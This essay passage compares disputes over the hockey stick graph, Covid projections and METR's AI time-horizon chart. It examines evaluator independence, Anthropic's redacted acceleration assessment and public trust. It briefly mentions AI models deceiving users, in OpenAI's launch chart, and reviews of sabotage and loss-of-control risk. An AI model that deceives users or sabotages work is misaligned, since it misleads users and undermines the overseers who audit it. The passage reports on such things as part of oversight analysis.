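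Others object to METR's whole position. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) discusses a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that want independent evaluators inside AI companies. Bak-Coleman, who calls claims that AI will destroy humanity "crank", mapped the links between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund this work, and found money and staff moving between all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were called "Cleaner Futures". Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning of METR staff's connections. Bak-Coleman wants people to apply that test to the whole network.

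His objection is about authors, but it differs in kind from a complaint about open borders because financial and personal ties can affect a judgment. Closeness to the companies would tempt an evaluator to play down danger, while money from donors who fear AI would tempt it to exaggerate danger. These ties matter more when outsiders can't repeat the work. ErnestScribbler could check the doubling time from METR's published data without trusting anyone there, but nobody outside can do that for the Anthropic assessment. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and Anthropic explained that it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers, but readers still have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence showed.

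## Correcting errors and choosing who reviews the dispute

Nobody can repeat a calculation without the material that went into it. The makers of the four graphs differed widely in what they released and how soon, and some of the most bitter arguments were over material that outsiders didn't have.

### What the makers released

In April 2003 McIntyre asked Mann for the data behind the hockey stick, and a colleague of Mann's sent a file that McIntyre and McKitrick used for their first critique. Mann replied that the file was faulty and that the right records had been on his server all along. The two sides argued for months about which records the 1998 paper had used. In July 2004 Mann, Bradley and Hughes published a corrigendum in *Nature* with a new list of data series, because the original list had included some they hadn't used and left out others they had. They wrote that none of the errors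 affected their results. Mann released the main program only in the summer of 2005, after Barton's letters and seven years after the paper. If McIntyre had had the program in 2003, he could have seen at once which records it read, and he probably wouldn't have published a version of the graph that left so many out.

Imperial released the program behind Report 9 about six weeks after the report, when Britain had been in lockdown for a month. Critics could fairly complain that the program had been tidied for release and was no longer the one that produced the figures. Moore had little to release, since rivals could count the components on a chip themselves.

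METR publishes its analysis code, raw data and a dated change log. In the entry for 3 March 2026, it reports a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too steep. If a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and the slope *s* in METR's formula is 0.6, the model's 50% time horizon is about 5 hours. If an unnecessary penalty flattens the slope to 0.55, the same success rate gives 5.7 hours. This kind of error inflates the strongest models' horizons most, because most of METR's tasks are much shorter than those horizons.

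The log entry is a single sentence and doesn't give the size of the change, so a journalist who had already printed 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 had to notice the new figure on their own. But METR keeps the 2025 version of the chart beside the current one, so readers can see how far a change of tasks moved each model. It also posted its warning about readings above 16 hours on 8 May, the same day it added the Mythos model that made the warning necessary.

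### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Experts who hesitate to publish error bars or corrections often fear losing the public's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested part of this concern in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). One experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw it with a range, and others were told in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning came in words.

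*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports five survey experiments on Covid projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty raised short-term support for using the projections. Learning that projections had been reversed reduced that gain and could lower trust in science.

Giving a range therefore seems to do little harm, and it can make a later revision look less like a reversal. IHME's first range for American deaths was just wide enough to include the toll four months later, but the public argument was about its falling central estimate. Neither set of experiments followed people through years of dispute in which opponents quoted every correction, so the harm to Mann or METR could be greater.

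### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR could publish much less when it assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

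Adding other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some staff put the speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave those answers little weight.

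These figures matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic said in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public text that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2, so anyone who wants to know which side the true figure is on needs the evidence Anthropic redacted.

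The company could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that the company had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing parts. Earlier redactions had been modest. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in March, it contained five redactions, and METR checked whether Anthropic had labelled each one correctly. The November redactions covered most of the key evidence. METR wrote that some were hard to describe without revealing their content, and that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

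Anthropic has given two kinds of reason for withholding information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing and training, was commercially sensitive. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a House of Commons committee, White (2026) wrote that the redacted material could accelerate other AI developers. People who fear a race between AI companies have some cause to accept this, because evidence about what speeds up AI research also shows others how to do it. But the same reason covers almost anything a company would want to keep from competitors, and Anthropic itself judged what the reason covered here.

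METR has shown some willingness to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

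Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence, and compared two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. Both versions can be true, but only readers of the private one would have known how close the estimate was to 2. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that evidence about risk should be public because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Auditors therefore have no agreed standard to apply, and outsiders can't help develop one from conclusions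 alone.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thought METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly and had one of Anthropic's own models redraw the graph from public data with different lines. If progress jumped with the Mythos models and then continued on a steeper line, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. If the steeper line started ten weeks after the first Mythos model, the ratio was 1.69. On METR's graph, the score rises about 29 points a year after the bend, which implies about 15 a year before it. A single jump of 4.5 points followed by 24.5 points a year reaches the same score after twelve months, so it is hard to tell the two apart with a year of noisy data.

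The redrawn chart puts the estimate below the policy's threshold but still shows a clear acceleration. dprkay concluded that the current pace is probably about double, and that it was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. Mowshowitz observed that public models alone would fit a one-off step at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, and that the points for unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, rule this out.

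The Commons committee is still trying to see the full text, which its chairman, Liam Byrne, requested on 27 November. White refused on 4 December, while accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that reasons against publication do not justify withholding the text from a committee.

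### Two reviews of the hockey stick

In 2006 two groups reported to Congress on the hockey stick within a month of each other. Boehlert had requested the report from the National Research Council's panel, led by the Texas climate scientist Gerald North, and Barton had requested the one from Edward Wegman's team.

| | North panel | Wegman's team |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well do scientists know the temperatures of the past 2,000 years? | Were McIntyre and McKitrick right about Mann's statistics? |
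| Members | 12, from several climate sciences and statistics | 3 statisticians |
| Method | Public hearing with both sides, published research, a small simulation | Rerunning McIntyre and McKitrick's code, mapping Mann's co-authors |
| Centring | Faulty, with little effect on the final curve | Faulty, and fatal to the claim |
| "Warmest decade in 1,000 years" | Less certain than Mann had claimed | Unsupported |

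The North panel had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the past 400 years. It had less confidence in comparisons with the years 900 to 1600 and very little in comparisons with earlier years. The panel found it "plausible" that the last few decades were the warmest in a thousand years, but put less trust in claims about single decades or years. It also advised researchers to avoid strip-bark trees, which include the disputed bristlecones, and thought published error bands were too narrow.

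The two groups therefore agreed about the mathematics, as North told Barton's committee at a hearing that July. They differed because they had asked different questions. Wegman's team showed that the faulty step could produce a hockey stick in a summary of tree-ring data, but didn't work out how correcting it would change the finished temperature curve. The North panel examined that curve and other teams' reconstructions. Wegman's findings were enough to judge the 1998 paper's procedure, but a legislator couldn't use them to determine whether recent warmth was unusual.

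Wegman's team also counted 43 people who had written papers with Mann and inferred that the field was too close-knit for independent peer review. But in a small field most specialists have worked together, and the team didn't know who had refereed the papers.

In late 2009 the pseudonymous blogger Deep Climate began to find passages in Wegman's report that closely followed other people's writing, including a textbook by Bradley. Bradley complained to George Mason University, Wegman's employer. A paper on co-author networks by Wegman and colleagues had grown out of the report, and in 2011 a statistics journal retracted it because parts of it were copied. The university reprimanded Wegman over that paper in 2012 but found no misconduct in the report to Congress.

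The copied passages were mostly background on tree rings and social networks. They are a reason to distrust the argument about peer review, which the retracted paper had developed, but they don't affect the centring error, which several specialists had confirmed. Wegman's report illustrated the bias with 12 hockey sticks made from noise. Deep Climate found that these came from a file in which McIntyre and McKitrick's program had saved only the 100 most strongly bent of 10,000 results, so a typical result would have looked much less striking.

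### Inquiries after the emails

The emails from the University of East Anglia led to a Commons committee report and two panels set up by the university, all in 2010. Pennsylvania State University, Mann's employer, held an inquiry and cleared him, and the inspector general of the National Science Foundation closed another in 2011. None found that scientists had fabricated data.

The choice of panel members was disputed from the start. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, resigned from Muir Russell's panel within a day of its launch, when an interview surfaced in which he had defended the scientists. Critics also objected to Geoffrey Boulton, who had worked at East Anglia for years, and to Ron Oxburgh, chairman of the other panel, who had business interests in wind power. Oxburgh's panel read 11 of the unit's papers and published a short report explaining that it had not assessed whether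 the conclusions were correct. Russell's panel examined conduct, so neither report established whether the science was right.

The most persuasive work by Russell's team was a check of the thermometer record, which critics suspected the unit of tampering with. The team downloaded the public station data, wrote its own program and got a similar curve in less than two days. The physicist Richard Muller had publicly attacked the hockey stick and doubted the thermometer record, but his Berkeley Earth project, partly paid for by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch, reported in 2011 that the warming was real. The blogger Anthony Watts, who had promised to accept whatever the project found, then rejected the result.

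In March 2010, the United Nations and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to review the IPCC after it admitted that its 2007 assessment had wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The council's 12-member panel, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, found that expert reviewers had questioned the glacier claim before publication and that the chapter's authors had not dealt with their comments. The panel recommended stronger powers for the editors who check authors' replies to reviewers, consistent language for uncertainty, and a conflict-of-interest policy. The IPCC had no such policy when Mann was a lead author of the chapter that assessed his own graph. It adopted one in 2011, along with a procedure for correcting errors.

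### The Covid inquiry and its own estimate

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, could compel people to give evidence. In 2023 the Cabinet Office wanted to remove material it considered irrelevant from Boris Johnson's messages and notebooks before handing them over. The High Court ruled that the inquiry must see the material and decide for itself what was relevant.

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported that governments had done "too little, too late". Its best-known figure was an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48% of them. The estimate came from modelling by researchers at Imperial College, whose earlier model was part of the dispute. Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, had worked back from dates of death and argued that infections were probably falling before the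 lockdown of 23 March 2020.

Locking down a week earlier would have halved deaths if infections doubled once in the week before lockdown. If they doubled every three and a half days, as Ferguson described, they would have doubled twice that week, and acting a week earlier would have prevented about three-quarters of the deaths. The lower figure implies that growth had already slowed as people began to stay at home. If Wood is right, the legal order did less than the inquiry's figure implies, and the government's advice to avoid contact, issued on 16 March, did more. Giving that advice a week earlier would then also have saved lives, so his objection weakens the claim about lockdown more than the claim about delay. The inquiry could have defended its estimate more easily if it had published a range from several modelling groups beside the single number.

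### Who could review an AI chart

Both sides of the hockey stick dispute still quote the North panel. McIntyre cites its advice on strip-bark trees, and Mann cites its use of the word "plausible". It helped that the panel included statisticians and John Christy, a climate scientist known for doubting forecasts of severe warming, and that it heard both sides in public. It also helped that the panel's question mattered to policy and that the data and code it needed were public by 2006.

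METR's time-horizon chart would suit a panel of that kind, run by the National Academies or a statistical society. Most of the statistics need only public data, as Nguyen and Fithian showed, but the panel would need METR's private tasks to check the human baselines. If 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, the panel could detect any shared error larger than about 25% by collecting five new successful attempts on each of 30 tasks and comparing them with METR's existing three or so per task. Those 150 attempts, by people METR hadn't recruited, would address much of Witkin's complaint.

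The International AI Safety Report already brings experts together for governments, but its chairman, Bengio, has used the chart in his own talks. Epoch AI is best placed to check Anthropic's version of the index because it made the original. However, in 2025 it admitted that it should have disclosed sooner that OpenAI had paid for one of its mathematics benchmarks.

Assessing a company from the inside also requires access. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company, but it chooses them itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise and tests leading models before release, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, though, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September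 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model.

Congress can subpoena an American company, but a Commons committee has little practical means of enforcing a demand for evidence. Legislatures also seldom have the staff to judge the evidence they get. Boehlert dealt with this by referring his question to the academy. A committee could do the same now by obtaining the unredacted report and letting a few statisticians and AI researchers without ties to rival developers read it in confidence. These reviewers could then publish their own estimate of the speed-up and decide which details to withhold. Anthropic says it made the redactions because other developers might use the material, and those developers would not see it under this arrangement.

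## Measuring what a dispute did to an institution's credibility

None of the inquiries into the East Anglia emails could show whether people went on trusting climate scientists. The answer also depends on whose trust is measured. Specialists show trust by building on the work and repeating its findings in later assessments. Citation counts are a weaker sign, because critics also cite the papers they attack. Officials show trust by continuing to use an institution's advice in their decisions. Surveys can measure the public's trust, ideally by asking the same question before and after the dispute.

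Even a clear fall in trust between two surveys doesn't prove that the dispute caused it, because trust in most institutions may be falling at the same time, or the fall may have started earlier. A comparison with a group that wasn't involved in the dispute helps. Around the time of the emails, Americans' trust in scientists as a source on global warming fell by about eight points, but their trust in television weather reporters fell by about ten.

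### American opinion after the emails

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from late 2008 and the turn of 2010, a few weeks after the Climategate emails appeared. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. About three in ten had heard of the emails, and roughly half of those said the story had lowered their trust in scientists. Leiserowitz and colleagues concluded that the emails had a significant effect on trust, mainly among conservatives and strongly individualistic people.

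The timing limits how much the emails can explain. The Pew Research Center, asking a similar question, had already recorded a fall from 71% to 57% between April 2008 and October 2009, the month before the emails came out. Leiserowitz himself thought that rising unemployment and the fight over health care had pushed climate change out of the news. People's accounts of why they lost trust are also weak evidence, since someone who already distrusted climate scientists could easily say that the emails had deepened that distrust.

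Few Americans knew much about the emails, although the story had dominated climate blogs for months. According to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, about a third of Americans in June 2010 remembered hearing or reading something about them, and 71% of that third could recall no details. Only about one American in ten could therefore say anything specific. Jon Krosnick, who led the survey, wrote that summer that overall trust in environmental scientists had not fallen.

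In Britain, where the emails came from, YouGov (2013) asked people in 2012 and 2013 how far they trusted thirteen groups to tell the truth about climate change. Respondents trusted senior climate academics and scientists in general more than the other groups. The surveys can't show whether trust was higher before 2009, but they make a collapse unlikely.

The share of Americans who believe in global warming recovered to about 70% by the autumn of 2012 and has mostly stayed near or above that level in recent years. But trust in climate scientists differs widely by party. In 2016 Pew found that 70% of liberal Democrats had a lot of trust in them to give full and accurate information, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. The emails may have widened this gap, which already existed. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat found that conservatives had the highest trust in science of any political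 group in 1974 and the lowest by 2010, and much of that decline came before the hockey stick appeared.

### Mann's standing, and his lawsuit

Mann's standing among specialists is easier to judge. He won the Tyler Prize, a leading environmental award, in 2019, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2020. Honours can reflect sympathy for someone under attack as well as respect for the work, so it matters more that other teams using different methods kept finding that recent warmth was unusual.

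Governments also kept using the IPCC. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the panel for a report on 1.5 °C of warming, which appeared in 2018, and they later approved the summaries of its next full assessment line by line. The United States is the main exception. In January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the panel and dozens of other international bodies. The order came more than a decade after the IPCC had reformed its procedures, and it is more consistent with his views on climate policy than with any new discovery about the IPCC's graphs.

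Mann tried to prove in court that attacks on the hockey stick had damaged him. In 2012 Rand Simberg, on a Competitive Enterprise Institute blog, compared him to a convicted child abuser, writing that he had "molested and tortured data". Mark Steyn quoted the comparison on *National Review*'s website and called the graph fraudulent. Mann sued both writers and their publishers. A judge dismissed the publishers from the case in 2021, and in February 2024 a jury in Washington found that both writers had defamed him. It awarded Mann $1 in compensation from each, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn.

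The $1 awards are the part of the verdict that bears on credibility. To win on defamation, Mann had to show that the statements were false and that the writers had known it or recklessly disregarded the truth. The jury found that he had shown this, but evidently not that he had lost much as a result. His lawyers had argued that he lost research grants after the posts. In March 2025 the judge found that they and Mann had acted in bad faith by showing the jury a misleading table of those losses, which listed one grant at about $9.7 million when the true figure was about $112,000.

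That month the judge also cut Steyn's punitive damages to $5,000. He had already ordered Mann to pay about $530,000 of *National Review*'s legal costs, and that spring he added nearly as much for the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Simberg. Mann therefore owed far more than he had won. The finding of defamation survived the 2025 rulings, and both sides could still appeal. Mann's opponents can cite the sanction as a reason to doubt his honesty, and it is fair criticism of his conduct in the case, but it doesn't affect the temperature reconstruction, which the trial could not test.

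### When a critic gains official standing

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five authors whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen. They included Ross McKitrick, who had helped expose the centring error, and John Christy, who had sat on the North panel. The five argued that carbon dioxide warming appeared less damaging economically than commonly believed and that aggressive policies to cut emissions could do more harm than good. The review covered climate sensitivity, extreme weather, sea level, crops and economics, so its case didn't depend on the hockey stick.

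More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded quickly, publishing over 400 pages of criticism in September that called the review unfit to inform policy. They said it used evidence selectively and misrepresented the studies it cited. The National Academies separately concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. Environmental organisations sued over how Wright had set up the group, and he disbanded it. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees.

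On the day the review came out, the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. American limits on vehicle emissions depended on that finding. When the agency completed the repeal in February 2026, it said it was not relying on the review. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. States, health groups and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court.

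In 2010 the same agency rejected all the petitions to withdraw the finding, including several that cited the East Anglia emails. It withdrew the finding sixteen years later, under a different president. McKitrick's standing with officials rose in 2025 without any comparable change among climate scientists. The department's choice of authors mostly reflects the result of an election, so it is a poor measure of how much the hockey stick dispute damaged the credibility of climate science.

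### Trust in the CDC

*Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025), by the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that public trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell from 85% at the start of the pandemic to 57% by July 2025. Republicans accounted for most of the fall. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* quotes KFF's president as saying that 90% of Republicans had trusted the agency six years earlier. Overall trust was 47% by January 2026 (KFF, 2026). The later polls asked specifically about vaccine information, so part of the fall may be due to the different question.

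Another series of polls shows trust falling at a different time. Trust in the agency's health recommendations stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, PBS reports. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) recorded a fall from 77% to 50% in about a year. By these figures, most of the recent loss came after the second Trump administration took over the agency, when the pandemic curves were five years old.

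The partisan pattern supports that reading. KFF found that 88% of Democrats trusted the agency's vaccine information in September 2023, 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026. Republicans' trust rose by ten points between 2023 and 2025, according to The Independent's report on KFF's polling. In January 2026, 43% of Republicans trusted the agency, which had just cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination. Among people who had heard about the cut, which Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had predicted would rebuild trust, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said more.

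Trust in scientists in general moved much less. Pew found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73% in late 2023 and 77% in October 2025. Democrats stayed close to 90%, while Republicans fell from about 85% to the low sixties before recovering slightly. This loss didn't reverse when the presidency changed hands, so it probably reflects the pandemic years more than the CDC's present leadership.

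Very little of this evidence is about graphs. The best-known projections of American deaths came from IHME and Imperial College, so a loss of trust in the CDC is a poor measure of those curves' effect. The CDC also changed its own advice, first telling healthy people that they didn't need masks and then recommending them in April 2020. In February 2022 Gillian SteelFisher of Harvard and colleagues surveyed 4,208 Americans about their reasons for trusting or distrusting health agencies. People with less trust mainly thought that recommendations were inconsistent and politically influenced, and the least trusting also complained of private-sector influence and excessive restrictions. The survey didn't separate school closures from mask rules in the complaint about restrictions.

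Projections could still have done harm indirectly, since officials used them to justify the restrictions. Kreps and Kriner's experiments also suggest that reversed projections can lower trust in science. But a parent whose child missed a year of school would have had reason to be angry even if every curve had been right. Graphs probably account for a small part of the fall in trust. Estimating the percentage would require surveys that asked the same people about projections and restrictions separately, more than once.

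### British modellers after the first lockdown

Neil Ferguson left SAGE, the British government's emergency scientific committee, in May 2020 after a newspaper reported that he had broken the distancing rules he had helped inspire. His departure was unrelated to his model. He continued to advise through other committees, and Imperial's team kept supplying estimates.

The clearest sign of lost influence came in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. SAGE's papers included scenarios with between 600 and 6,000 deaths a day if the government added no restrictions. Ministers added none, and daily deaths peaked below 300. This was a fairer test of the modelling than the winter of 2020, because the government did roughly what the scenarios assumed. Many of the scenarios assumed that Omicron was about as severe as the previous variant, but it was milder. Some Conservative MPs had attacked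 the modellers throughout, and Rishi Sunak, who was chancellor during the Omicron wave, complained the following summer that the government had given scientists too much power.

Ministers had also changed their minds about the harms of lockdown. Most adults had received vaccines by then, and another lockdown would have met fierce opposition in the governing party, so distrust of models can't fully explain their refusal. The government kept SAGE, and the public inquiry later relied on Imperial researchers for its best-known estimate. British officials seem to have become more willing to overrule modellers while continuing to consult them.

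### OpenAI's bar charts

OpenAI made embarrassing mistakes in some of the charts it showed at the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. One compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, the older o3 69.1% and GPT-4o 30.8%, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, so GPT-5's lead of 5.8 points over o3 looked like a lead of 44. Another chart, showing how often the models deceived users, listed GPT-5 at 50% but drew its bar shorter than o3's bar for 47.4%. The correct figure for GPT-5 was 16.5%.

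Viewers noticed the mistake in OpenAI's slides within minutes. Sam Altman called it a "mega chart screwup", and the charts in the company's written announcement were correct. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 700 million then to 800 million by October. This growth doesn't show that the mistake was harmless, since the number might have risen faster without it, and customers don't choose a chatbot by its maker's slides. Users were also much angrier that week about OpenAI withdrawing GPT-4o, which it soon restored.

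These charts were easy to correct because most of the bars had the right numbers printed on them. A reader who doubts a time horizon has no such number to check it against. METR had tested GPT-5 before the launch and published its own estimate, so readers who distrusted OpenAI's slides had another source. METR could run those tests only because OpenAI had given it access.

### METR as an informal umpire

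No law gives METR authority over AI companies. In 2024 it publicly corrected the impression that it already formally audited them, saying its earlier tests were informal pilots. Its influence comes from people accepting its measurements. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons, and researchers who dispute METR's methods still use its data.

Officials are divided. METR lists the British AI Security Institute as a partner and funder and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. But Curi reported in September that some White House officials and some AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models, although competitors have their own reasons to find fault with each other's work.

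METR says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its rule on employees used to be looser. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, writing on a forum as elizabethbarnes, had earlier said that METR was open to donations from individual laboratory employees, though not senior decision-makers, if they stayed below half of its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. With that much philanthropic money, METR can more easily risk displeasing a company.

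Some of METR's philanthropic funding comes from people who have invested in AI companies. Its listed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's charity. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it. METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies is still true, but it doesn't cover whether its donors would gain if Anthropic did well. Tallinn has also warned for years that AI could kill everyone, so it isn't obvious which way his money would bias an evaluator.

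METR uses free tokens (computing credits) from the companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a hostile newsletter article, argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a payment in kind. That is partly right. Tokens used for evaluations are not a payment, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, just as a food inspector has to take samples. Using free tokens for METR's own engineering is harder to defend, because METR would have to buy them if the companies stopped supplying them.

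The same article quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some AI lab staff also have desks. SE Gyges thinks an accounting firm with such ties would have to withdraw. The article also traces a $10 million grant that METR received from a RAND programme back to the charity Coefficient Giving, whose former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. SE Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. The disclosed ties justify the complaint even if that suspicion is wrong.

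METR's defence is its policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in each assessment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found gaps in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard. He reported that its employment check missed recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it was lenient about family and friends, and that donors could hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Most of these gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator could, for example, bar staff from assessing a company within two years of working there, though this would exclude some of the few people who understand the company's systems.

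Dependence on access is harder to fix with a conflict-of-interest rule. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, published in October, exclude anyone financially or operationally dependent on the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company supplied the METR team with equipment and workspace. Anthropic can also end the arrangement. The forum's model is the resident inspector at an American nuclear plant, but the government pays that inspector and normally moves them to another site after seven years at most. The plant's owner can't remove them.

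METR has published findings that its hosts would not have chosen, such as its criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May. Its 2025 trial of AI coding tools also went against the industry's claims. Developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. METR later estimated that newer tools probably gave a speedup of about 20%, so it has published results that suited each side. These cases are good evidence against crude influence, but they can't rule out milder wording in a report or an evaluator avoiding a question because it wants to come back.

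Outsiders can track redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR was just as open about Anthropic's much heavier redactions in November, so its honesty isn't in question, but readers must now take more on trust than they did in the spring.

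There appear to be no published surveys of trust in METR or in AI evaluators as a group. Polls show wide support for independent testing of AI, but they give little evidence of whether people would believe a particular tester. Without a baseline, nobody could tell whether a later dispute had damaged METR's reputation.

A baseline survey would be cheap, and it should ask a few hundred legislative staff, regulators, AI researchers and technology journalists how much they trust METR and, for comparison, a body such as the National Academies. A poll of the general public would be less useful. If 5% of adults have heard of METR, a sample of 1,000 would include about 50 people with an opinion, and their answers would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The survey should also record respondents' party, since the American figures on climate and health suggest that average trust could stay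 steady while the two parties moved apart.
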